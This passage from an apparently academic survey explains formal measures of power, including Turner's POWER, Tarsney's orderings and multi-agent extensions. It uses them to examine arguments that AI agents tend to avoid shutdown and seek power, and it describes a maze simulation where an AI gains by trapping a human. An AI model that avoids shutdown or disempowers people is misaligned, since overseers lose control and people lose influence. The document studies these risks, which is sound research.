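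POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function, V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the current reward and leaves γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the next step. The weights γ, γ², … sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the future rewards an agent can expect if it acts optimally. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

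Suppose an agent can move from s to any of k end states, where it will stay forever, and the rewards of these states are independent random draws from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best policy is to move to the end state with the highest reward, M, and collect M at every later step. V*(s, γ) − R(s) is then M × γ/(1 − γ), and POWER is simply the average of M. The highest of k draws is below x only if all of them are, which has probability x^k, so

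POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

An agent with one possible future has a POWER of 1/2. With three it has 3/4, and with 99 it has 99/100. Each additional future adds less than the one before, so going from three to 99 raises POWER by 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 gained by going from one to three. If the options in the warehouse example were end states of this kind, the AI system's ninety new options would raise its POWER only from 10/11 to 100/101, and the manager's would stay at 10/11.

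The discount rate makes no difference in these cases because every end state is one step away. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal post on the theory, gives an example where it does matter. An agent can eat candy forever, or wait one step and then choose between eating chocolate forever and hugging a friend forever. An agent that cares only about the next reward picks the better of candy and waiting, so its POWER is 2/3. A very patient agent picks the best of the three end states, so its POWER is close to 3/4.

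An agent with only one possible future controls nothing, but its POWER is 1/2 because that is the future's average reward over random goals. Barry would call this 1/2 luck. Penrose subtracted the corresponding 1/2 from a voter's probability of success, but POWER includes it. Including it does not change how POWER ranks an agent's situations, but it makes ratios misleading. An agent with 99 possible futures has about twice the POWER of one that has been shut down, yet it would be odd to call it only twice as powerful.

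### Other agents as part of the environment

The formula has no term for anyone except the agent. Other people's behaviour is part of the rule that determines which state follows each action. Turner's post illustrates this with tic-tac-toe, where a fixed policy determines the reply to each of the agent's moves. In one position, five moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five other final outcomes open. If all ten outcomes are equally likely to be the best, and the agent cares mostly about the distant future, the sixth move is optimal for 50% of goals and each of the others for 10%. The agent's POWER is about 10/11 in this position, 5/6 after the sixth move and 1/2 once the game is over.

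If the opponent followed a different policy, the same moves could lead to different outcomes, and the agent's POWER could change. POWER can therefore be relational in the sense used for the voting indices, but it is not a share. The opponent has no POWER in this model, so a gain in the agent's POWER cannot appear as a loss of POWER for the opponent.

In a review of the post, John Wentworth argues that a Markov decision process is a poor model for this purpose because it treats the state of the world as a single object. This makes it hard to describe several agents competing for the same resources, or to say which parts of the world an agent controls. Turner agreed. Applying POWER to several agents at once requires further assumptions about how they respond to each other.

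### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Whether one state has more POWER than another depends on the distribution of goals. If the agent's goal is certain to reward only the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore make claims about *most* distributions. They take any distribution and consider every version of it produced by reshuffling which states get which rewards.

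Their eight-state environment has a room on the left, a room on the right and a shutdown state. A goal that rewards a single state has eight versions. Three of them make it best to go right, three make it best to go left, and one makes it best to shut down. The last rewards only the starting state, to which the agent can't return, so it makes no difference what the agent does. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most versions if at least as many versions satisfy it as satisfy its reverse. Going left is therefore better than shutting down for most versions, since three favor going left and one favors shutting down. Left and right tie, with three versions each.

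The agent can stay in either inner state of the right room, but it must leave one of the inner states of the left room after each visit. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed and γ is 1/2, the inner states on the right have a POWER of 2/3, the inner state on the left where the agent can stay has 11/18, and shutdown has 1/2.

The main results say when such rankings hold in general:

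- Suppose that, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, everything the agent can do from state B is also something it can do from state A. Then for any discount rate and any initial distribution, A has more POWER than B under at least as many reshufflings as the reverse.
- Suppose two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent cannot otherwise reach, and the first part contains such a copy of the second. Then the first action is also at least as likely to be optimal under most reshufflings.
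- Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Then it tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay forever, if there are other states like that. Shutdown is one such state and has no exit, so the agent tends to avoid it.

The first result follows from swapping the labels. The swap turns every distribution under which B has more POWER into one under which A has more, and it never turns two different distributions into the same one. The distributions that favour B therefore cannot outnumber those that favour A.

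In the video game Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most goals, even when they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

These results assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, an agent that acts optimally, and enough symmetry for one part of the environment to contain a copy of another. Saying that the results hold for "most" goals also assumes that every reshuffling counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reshufflings may be more likely than others in practice.

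It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER depends on how much value an agent can achieve on each goal, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals it is best for. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and an agent can achieve values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 from one state and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 from another. The second state has the higher average, about 0.63 against 0.4, but the first is better for two of the three goals.

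### From keeping options open to taking over

Thorstad distinguishes three claims called instrumental convergence. The first is that some things would help to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The third, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that the danger argument needs the third claim, and that the theorems do not establish it.

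One reason is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. They might explain why an AI system already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. An agent that values its options also may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even reduce the agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

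Defenders can answer that people who can switch an agent off threaten nearly everything it might want to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes an argument of this kind, treating human override as a cost to the agent whatever its goal. But it concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". An agent might have some reason to remove a human veto and a much stronger reason not to, such as the risk of failing or concern for the people involved.

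Turner and colleagues do not say they have proved the third claim. Their statement about accumulating resources is only a conjecture, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Defenders can also say that the argument doesn't need near-certainty. Tarsney thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He adds that the more interesting question is how likely such an agent would be to seek power if it had a small chance of succeeding and a lot to lose by failing.

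Thorstad's second objection is that reshuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it was likely to have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would turn him into a robber, but this doesn't show that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most reshufflings give some crime the highest value, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks an intelligent system with reasonably good training could likewise be very unlikely to end up with most of the values that reshuffling produces.

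This seems right, so the theorems need support from evidence about training. Turner and colleagues had already replied that designers will try to specify good reward functions but may find it hard to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results from optimal policies to decision-makers that one could redirect towards other goals, although "most" still refers to reshufflings of goals. In a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in 2023, Turner calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. Other researchers still rely on the broader idea. In a reply to critics of their work on alignment, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne maintain that instrumental convergence suggests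 AI systems will seek power.

A third objection applies to POWER as a measure as well as to its predictions. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If Dreamland has 99 states with independent uniform rewards, entering it gives the agent a POWER of 0.99.

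If defenders accept this result, AI developers could apparently remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state. The second answer is more plausible. It implies that analysts should count states as different only if the agent's likely goals distinguish them, since otherwise they could raise an agent's POWER by describing the same outcome in 99 slightly different ways. But this rule requires the kind of information about goals that the theorem was supposed to do without.

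### Ranking power without averaging

Tarsney compares power without choosing a particular distribution of goals. He describes an agent's situation by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it can bring about. For example, an agent that can guarantee outcome X or outcome Y can also toss a coin to decide between them. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways.

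He tests each definition on a *random agent*, which maximises expected utility but whose utilities come from an unknown distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any utility function, and must give the agent some preference between outcomes. A ranking of situations is *instrumentally convergent* if random agents tend to choose the higher-ranked of two situations under every such distribution.

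| Ordering | Situation A gives more power than B if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | every lottery that B offers lies strictly inside the range that A offers | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes of B | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
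| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes of B | is more likely to choose A than B |

Under interiority, an agent in situation A can take any lottery available in B and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This benefits every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to satisfying interiority, because they help with almost any goal. Survival satisfies at least inclusion if, by doing nothing, a living agent could bring about the same lottery as a dead one. Free information never removes lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

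Real choices rarely satisfy the first two orderings, since most open some possibilities and close others. The two permuted orderings apply more widely, because they ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. But permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee that agents are more likely to choose the situation with more power. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap X and Y, the first option becomes one of the lotteries in the second, so the second option gives more power. But agents choose the first option if they prefer X to Y and the second if they prefer Y to X, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

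None of the four orderings is *complete*, meaning that each leaves some pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ordering can be instrumentally convergent. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares these two options:

- *Eliminate*: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three get a probability of 1/3 each.
- *Boost*: the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

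An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Eliminating the fourth gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting one of the good outcomes gives it only 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Boosting the good outcome gives it 1/2, while eliminating one of the bad ones gives it only 1/3.

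A distribution that makes nearly all agents easy to please therefore leads them to choose *eliminate*, and one that makes nearly all agents hard to please leads them to choose *boost*. Both distributions can treat the four outcomes alike without ruling out any utility function. A complete ordering that ranks one option above the other will be wrong about random agents under one of these distributions. An ordering that ranks them equally will be wrong under both, because it implies that agents are equally likely to choose either option.

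POWER can rank any two situations, but only given a distribution of goals. If the four outcomes are permanent and have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the rewards from lowest to highest are on average 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. Eliminating the worst outcome gives a POWER of (2/5 + 3/5 + 4/5)/3 = 3/5. Boosting the best gives 1/2 × 4/5 + 1/6 × (1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5) = 3/5, so the two options tie. *Eliminate* would have more POWER if most goals were satisfied by most of the outcomes, and *boost* would have more if most goals were satisfied by very few.

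Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little about what agents do when their options are not ranked by power. He thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than absolute power, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Many agents would therefore accept large sacrifices or risks to get it, unless they already expected to do well without it.

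The same reasoning applies to POWER. An agent that can reach every state in one step and stay there has the highest possible POWER under any distribution of rewards, so the choice of distribution matters less near the top of the scale. If future AI agents instead exist alongside many other powerful agents, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative about their behaviour. Absolute power in his sense also need not be exclusive, as in his pizza example.

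### Whose goals, and how much skill

POWER depends on a distribution of goals, much as the voting indices depend on a model of the voters. Just as the decision rule alone does not determine whether to use Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik, a description of the environment does not determine which goals POWER should average over.

A uniform distribution seems a poor choice for measuring effects on people, because it gives goals that nobody has as much weight as goals that people care about. Suppose a woman can choose among 99 permanent futures and loses one of them, a life with her family. Her POWER falls from 99/100 to 98/99, a loss of 1/9,900, and it would fall by the same amount if she lost a future that nobody would ever want. A distribution that gave more weight to common human goals would register a larger loss. But if the distribution contained only her present goals, she could gain POWER by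 coming to want what she could easily get. A distribution over goals that people might reasonably come to have would avoid both problems, though someone would have to decide which goals those are.

A different problem is that optimal value assumes the agent follows the best available policy, even if the agent has no way of finding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery. One policy open to any player is to buy the ticket that will win, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that every player is able to win.

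*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, gives a more striking example. If an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without saying what the buttons do, that person is not particularly empowered. The post warns against having an AI system optimise POWER or similar measures, because a system that had to maximise people's POWER could succeed by handing out such remotes.

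Suppose the remote has 99 buttons, each of which leads to a different permanent future, and the rewards are again independent and uniform. The optimal policy is to press the best button, so the holder's POWER is 99/100. But if she doesn't know which button does what, she can only press one at random, and her expected reward is 1/2, the same as if she had only one possible future. If she learns what three of the buttons do and presses the best of them, her expected reward is 3/4. Knowing what every button does would raise it to 99/100, although her POWER in the original sense would not change.

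Turner and colleagues propose a version of POWER that allows for this. It replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow, roughly the best one it knows about. In their example, an agent can go left, where it knows how to reach two end states, or right, where there are three. Two of those three each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10), and the agent has not found either of them. If rewards are independent and uniform and only the long run matters, standard POWER is higher on the right (3/4 versus 2/3). The revised version is higher on the left (2/3 versus 1/2), because the agent can reliably reach only one end state on the right.

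The revised version fits people better, but it requires a model of what they know and how well they plan. Without such a model, comparisons between people and AI systems are likely to be biased. A highly capable system presumably comes closer to acting optimally than a person, so standard POWER overstates the person's power by more. Standard POWER would also miss some ways people could lose influence. If AI systems made an economy too complicated for people to predict the results of their choices, every choice might remain available and their standard POWER would stay the same.

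## Average optimal value when several agents act

Single-agent POWER cannot show one agent's gain as another's loss, because it is defined for only one agent. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos gives each agent its own POWER value, using a definition he worked out in 2021 with Turner as his mentor.

### Best responses to fixed strategies

Stavrianos uses the example of a team project in which each member has her own goals for the finished product. How well a member can do depends on her teammates. She gets the best result the team can produce if they follow her instructions, and the worst if they sabotage her. More often, they pursue their own goals, which partly agree with hers.

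The definition of a player's power takes the other players' actual strategies as given. Those strategies are the player's situation in a game, just as the current state is an agent's situation in a single-agent environment. Turner first thought of defining power as what a player could achieve if everyone else worked against whatever goal she had.

Chance first gives each player a *type*, which determines her reward for every combination of the players' actions. A *strategy* is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, for each type a player might have. All players then act at the same time. If σ is the list of everyone's strategies, player i's POWER is

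POWERᵢ(σ) = E[ maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) ].

Here uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) is her expected reward from action a, given her type and the other players' strategies σ₋ᵢ, and E averages over the types she might have. Her own strategy doesn't appear in the formula because POWER depends on how well she could do, not what she does.

This definition leaves out a familiar kind of power, which comes from giving up an option. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who convincingly throws away her steering wheel gains an advantage because the other driver must then swerve to avoid a crash. Turner calls this problem intriguing but outside the scope of the project, which is about how one player's gain in power can reduce the power of others.

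### Constant-sum games

In a *constant-sum game*, such as chess, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is another's loss. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum equals c if and only if the players' strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

To see why, let Uᵢ(σ) be the average reward that player i actually gets. It can't exceed what she would get by responding to the others as well as possible, so

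POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ),

with equality exactly when her strategy is already a best response. Adding this up over all players gives

Σ POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(σ) = c.

If any player could improve on her strategy, her inequality is strict, and so is the inequality between the sums. The sums are therefore equal only if every player's strategy is a best response to the others, meaning the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

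Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann gets 1 if the sides match and Ben gets 1 if they differ, so c is 1.

| Ann's strategy | Ben's strategy | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair coin | Always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Fair coin | Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row Ann wins every time, but Ben could have won every time by showing tails. Each player's POWER is calculated with the other's choice held fixed, so the total counts the same point twice. When Ann starts flipping her coin, her POWER stays at 1, but Ben's falls to 1/2 because he can no longer exploit her. As players get better at taking their opportunities, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, a general pattern that Stavrianos calls *power-scarcity*.

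One commenter found the theorem rather obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves less for the others. Another objected that by this measure players have more power in total the worse they all play. Two chess beginners would have more POWER between them than two masters, although they would be no better off. The second commenter suggested measuring "useful power" instead, meaning a player's share of the total.

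The authors replied that this would force a fixed total on a quantity that doesn't have one, which seems misleading. They think total POWER really does fall as play improves, even if that sounds odd, because there are fewer mistakes to exploit.

The coin game supports the reply. From the first row to the second, Ann's share of the total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although she can achieve exactly what she could before. Her share rises only because Ben has lost an opportunity, which readers can see from the amounts but not from the shares. The normalised Banzhaf index causes the same kind of confusion when people use it without the absolute measure.

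But the commenter was right that high POWER may be of little use, because an agent may not know how to use it, like someone holding a remote control with unlabelled buttons. Ben can exploit Ann's habit of showing heads only if he knows about it, and neither chess beginner can find the strategy that would easily beat the other.

### When power is rivalrous

People's interests are rarely as opposed as those of chess players. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as in the best possible case. This also requires the players to coordinate. Suppose two people get a reward of 1 if they meet at a museum, 1/2 if they meet at a station and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the station, neither can do better by going elsewhere alone, so each has a POWER of 1/2 instead of 1.

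In Tarsney's pizza example, all the friends have absolute power at once because each would go along with anything another suggested. POWER makes it possible to calculate what happens when one of them stops deferring. Suppose there are three friends and three possible pizzas, and each friend's rewards for the pizzas are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. While the others defer, a friend can have whichever pizza she likes best, for an average reward of 3/4. If one of them, Iris, starts insisting on her own favourite, the results depend on how similar their tastes are:

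| Situation | Iris's POWER | POWER of each other friend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defers | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/4 |
| Iris insists, unrelated tastes | 3/4 | 1/2 | 7/4 |
| Iris insists, identical tastes | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/4 |
| Everyone orders a separate pizza | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/4 |

In the second row, the other two friends have lost POWER, although Iris has gained none. She could always have had her favourite pizza, but now she insists on it. Measuring POWER can therefore reveal a third party's loss even when nobody's POWER has risen. This property is desirable for cases where an AI system gains influence without being able to achieve more for itself.

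In the third row, the other friends' POWER doesn't fall, because Iris always orders what they would have chosen. But they can no longer bring about any other order, so they have lost their absolute power in Tarsney's sense. If goals are distributed so that people want the same things, POWER counts their luck in agreeing with the decision-maker as power. Measuring what the friends can bring about requires letting their goals vary independently of Iris's.

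Once Iris insists, power over the joint order is rivalrous. For one of the others to get his favourite every time, she has to give way, and her POWER then falls to 1/2. This happens even if their tastes are unrelated rather than opposed. If everyone orders a separate pizza, there is no rivalry, however much their tastes differ and however stubborn they are, unless the oven has room for only one pizza.

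Power is therefore rivalrous when people's goals depend on the same decision or the same limited resource, they want different things from it, and they will not defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power also has reason to disempower others. The example suggests that it does when the others would obstruct it, and that it has little or no reason to when they would defer to it or their choices don't affect it.

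### The link to the Banzhaf measure

In a yes-or-no vote, players may want different outcomes. To calculate POWER for such a vote, we assume that each player's reward if the motion passes and her reward if it fails are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that rewards are independent across players. A player does best by voting for the outcome she prefers, because in a simple game an extra yes vote never makes a winning coalition lose. She is equally likely to prefer either outcome, so from the other players' perspective she votes yes with probability 1/2, as in Banzhaf's model.

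Let βᵢ be player i's absolute Banzhaf value. Penrose's link between power and success gives her a probability of 1/2 + βᵢ/2 of getting the outcome she prefers. She then receives the higher of her two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, and otherwise the lower, which is 1/3 on average. Her POWER is therefore

POWERᵢ = (1/2 + βᵢ/2) × 2/3 + (1/2 − βᵢ/2) × 1/3 = 1/2 + βᵢ/6.

A dictator has βᵢ = 1 and a POWER of 2/3, the same as an agent choosing between two permanent futures. A dummy has βᵢ = 0 and a POWER of 1/2, the same as an agent with only one possible future. Under [51; 50, 49, 1], Ann has a POWER of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, while Ben and Cleo each have 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24.

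The choice of the uniform distribution affects only the scale. If the two rewards are drawn independently from another distribution without ties, with mean μ and expected maximum M, the same reasoning gives μ + βᵢ(M − μ). POWER therefore ranks voters in the same order as the absolute Banzhaf measure. It also falls when all voters lose power together. For example, when three equal voters switch from majority rule to unanimity, each voter's POWER falls from 7/12 to 13/24.

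The two approaches still differ on the baseline. Because POWER includes luck, Ann's POWER is only about 15% higher than Ben's, although her absolute Banzhaf value is three times his. The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of whether to divide by the total.

They can also differ in their assumptions about the other voters. Suppose the others all vote yes with the same unknown probability p, as in Straffin's model, and player i's rewards are independent of p. Then her probability of being pivotal is her Shapley–Shubik index, and her POWER is 1/2 plus one sixth of that index.

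Luck plays a larger part if the dummy's own preferences also follow p. A dictator and a dummy who each favour a motion with the same probability p agree two thirds of the time, like any two voters in Straffin's model. The dummy then gets the higher of her two rewards, which averages 2/3, with probability 2/3, and the lower, which averages 1/3, with probability 1/3. Her POWER rises above 1/2, to 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, although her vote never affects the outcome.

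This close match also depends on there being only two outcomes. POWER applies equally to games with many outcomes or with someone who controls the agenda, neither of which a simple game can represent.

### How an action shifts the expected outcome

Stavrianos also proposed IMPACT, a measure of how much an action affects an outcome, whether or not it helps the person who takes it. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021) defines it as the difference between the outcome we expect once we know the action and the outcome we expect if we know only what led to the action.

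Three games illustrate this. In the first, everyone flips a coin and the outcome is the number of heads. Each coin has an IMPACT of +1/2 if it lands heads and −1/2 if it lands tails. In the second, everyone wins if the number of heads is odd. Reversing any one coin would change the result, but each coin has an IMPACT of zero because knowing how it landed doesn't change the probability that the total is odd. In the third, a referee flips a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if the coin lands heads. Shouting "heads" always coincides with winning, but only the referee's coin has any IMPACT, because once we know how it landed, hearing the shouts doesn't change the probability of winning.

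Stavrianos proves that the variances of all the IMPACTs on an outcome sum to at most the variance of the outcome. He calls this *IMPACT-scarcity*. When Turner asked how this related to the Shapley value, Stavrianos replied that he suspected the two were analogous.

In a vote by fair coin flips, however, IMPACT matches the Banzhaf measure. Let the outcome be 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. Voting yes instead of no raises the chance of passing by the probability that the voter is pivotal, βᵢ. The average chance lies halfway between, so her vote has an IMPACT of +βᵢ/2 or −βᵢ/2, with a variance of βᵢ²/4. If the motion passes with probability A, which is Coleman's power to act, the outcome has a variance of A(1 − A). The scarcity result then becomes

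β₁² + β₂² + … + βₙ² ≤ 4A(1 − A).

Under [51; 50, 49, 1], the left-hand side is 9/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 11/16, and the upper bound is 4 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/16. This kind of scarcity therefore limits the voters' combined influence but does not fix it, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index fixes the total at 1.

The resemblance Stavrianos saw may be in his proof, which adds up the changes in the expected outcome as one learns each variable in turn. The Shapley value also adds players one at a time, but averages their contributions over every possible order. IMPACT does not average over orders, which may be why it gives the Banzhaf measure here.

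### A human and an AI system in a maze

A vote happens once, but people and AI systems may share an environment for a long time. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) simulates two agents in a maze, H for a human and A for a powerful AI system. Each agent can be in any of the maze's 31 cells, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions.

H learns first, alone in the maze, and finds the best policy for each of many random reward functions. The experimenters then freeze these policies, and A learns its own best policy against each of them. This order reflects an assumption that AI systems will learn so much faster than people that people will seem not to change.

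An agent's POWER in a joint position is the average future reward it gets from there. A gets this reward by playing a best response, as in Stavrianos's definition. H keeps following policies that were best before A arrived, so its POWER measures how well those policies work when A is present.

Harris and simonsdsuo gave the agents unrelated goals, with a correlation of zero between their rewards. They then calculated the correlation between the agents' POWER across all joint positions. If the two agents always had identical rewards, their POWER would be the same everywhere and this correlation would be 1. With unrelated goals, it was negative in every version:

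| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Positions that were good for the AI system therefore tended to be bad for the human, although neither was trying to thwart the other. In one pair of positions with a short horizon, H was in the same cell both times, but its POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A had more places to go. A's POWER hardly depended on where H was.

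When the agents can share a cell, neither can block the other, so A's location can affect H's POWER only if H's rewards depend on it. The simulation thus assumes that each agent cares where the other goes. The negative correlations in the first column are evidence about agents who care about the same features of the world, but not about how often people and AI systems would do so.

Forbidding the agents to share a cell creates a more direct conflict. With a short horizon, both agents lose POWER when they are adjacent and block each other. This shared loss makes the correlation less negative. With a long horizon, A has the most POWER in positions where it can trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H has much less POWER in those positions. When Harris and simonsdsuo varied γ, this effect appeared fairly suddenly at some value above 0.9.

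The trap shows how an agent can gain by restricting someone else even if it has no interest in harming them. But the size of the effect is hard to apply to people, because H never learns to avoid the corridor. The correlations compare positions with one another and don't measure how much H lost when A entered the maze. They also give every joint position equal weight, even those the agents would rarely reach.

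### One agent's power over another

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure a form of power over directly. Agent j's *1-step adversarial power* over agent i is how much worse i would do if j spent one time step acting as badly as possible for i and then went back to normal:

power of j over i = (i's expected return) − (i's expected return if j does its worst for one step).

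An agent can affect another without having power over it in this sense. Li and Dennis give an example in which one player's reward is −10, −9 or −8, depending only on her own choice. Even if all of the other player's actions contributed to these losses, he has no power over her because they are all equally bad for her.

In the vote with independent uniform rewards, this measure is also proportional to Banzhaf power. Suppose Ann votes against whatever Ben wants. She would have done so half the time anyway, and her vote matters only when she is pivotal, which has probability 3/4. She therefore changes the outcome for the worse with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Ben then gets the lower of his two rewards instead of the higher, for an average loss of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Her power over him is 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8, which is also the amount by which her own POWER exceeds a dummy's. In general, player j's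 "power over" any other player in such a vote is βⱼ/6, which equals j's "power to".

Outside such votes they can differ, and agents with exactly the same goals can have a great deal of power over one another. Li and Dennis mention an assembly line, where working together is efficient but a single failure stops production. They propose training agents to maximise

task reward − λ × (other agents' power over them),

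where λ determines how much efficiency to give up for safety. Suppose a player can choose an action worth 3 that an opponent could reduce to 0, or a protected action worth 2. The opponent has a power of 3 over her in the first case and none in the second. She should therefore choose protection if 3 − 3λ is less than 2, which means λ is greater than 1/3.

The penalty has to apply in every state, including states the agents never expect to reach. If it applied only at the start, an agent whose partner had misbehaved once would have no reason to limit the partner's power afterward, and would go back to trusting it.

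Li and Dennis prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which all agents balance reward and power optimally. The usual theorem guaranteeing a Nash equilibrium doesn't apply directly, because the penalty makes an agent's payoff depend on strategies as well as actions. They therefore construct a second game in which an adversary takes control of one of an agent's partners for a single step, with a probability set by λ. Playing well in the second game is equivalent to balancing reward and power in the first, so an equilibrium of one gives an equilibrium of the other.

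This suggests two training methods. *Sample Based Power Regularization* (SBPR) sometimes replaces a partner's action with a harmful one during training. *Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation* (PRIM) calculates the penalty at every step and subtracts it from the reward. Li and Dennis tested both in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks share all rewards. One cook can only reach onions, the other can only reach tomatoes, and every soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a private pot, and both can reach a third pot that is closer.

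If one cook uses the shared pot, the pair can make nine soups, but the other cook can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The figures below are averages, mostly over five training runs, and the power figures add up the power that the other cook has over the whole episode:

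| Version and training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pots, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary pots, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary pots, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

With ordinary pots, PRIM reduced the cooks' power over each other by about 60% and the task reward by about 10%. In the explosion version, it removed nearly all of this power with a similar loss of reward, while SBPR didn't reliably do so. The weight λ was only 0.0001 in that version, so harmful actions were too rare in SBPR's training for the agents to learn much from them. Under both SBPR and training on task reward alone, the measured power also varied enormously between runs, partly because either cook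 could end up using the shared pot.

These results matter for human disempowerment because shared goals do not remove this kind of power. Someone might do very well alongside an AI system and still depend on it to keep behaving the same way. POWER would not reveal this dependence because it takes the other agents' strategies as given.

But 1-step adversarial power compares an agent's current behaviour with the worst it could do, so an agent that already does its worst has no measured power. For example, a dictator who always votes against what a particular member wants has zero measured power over that member. The measure also covers only one harmful step at a time, so it can miss an agent that needs several steps to do serious damage.

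## What human disempowerment is and how researchers propose to measure it

The power measures described so far apply to votes, games and mazes. To judge whether any of them tracks human disempowerment, we need to define more exactly what people would lose. Philosophers and AI researchers have described several losses, and some have proposed ways to measure them.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

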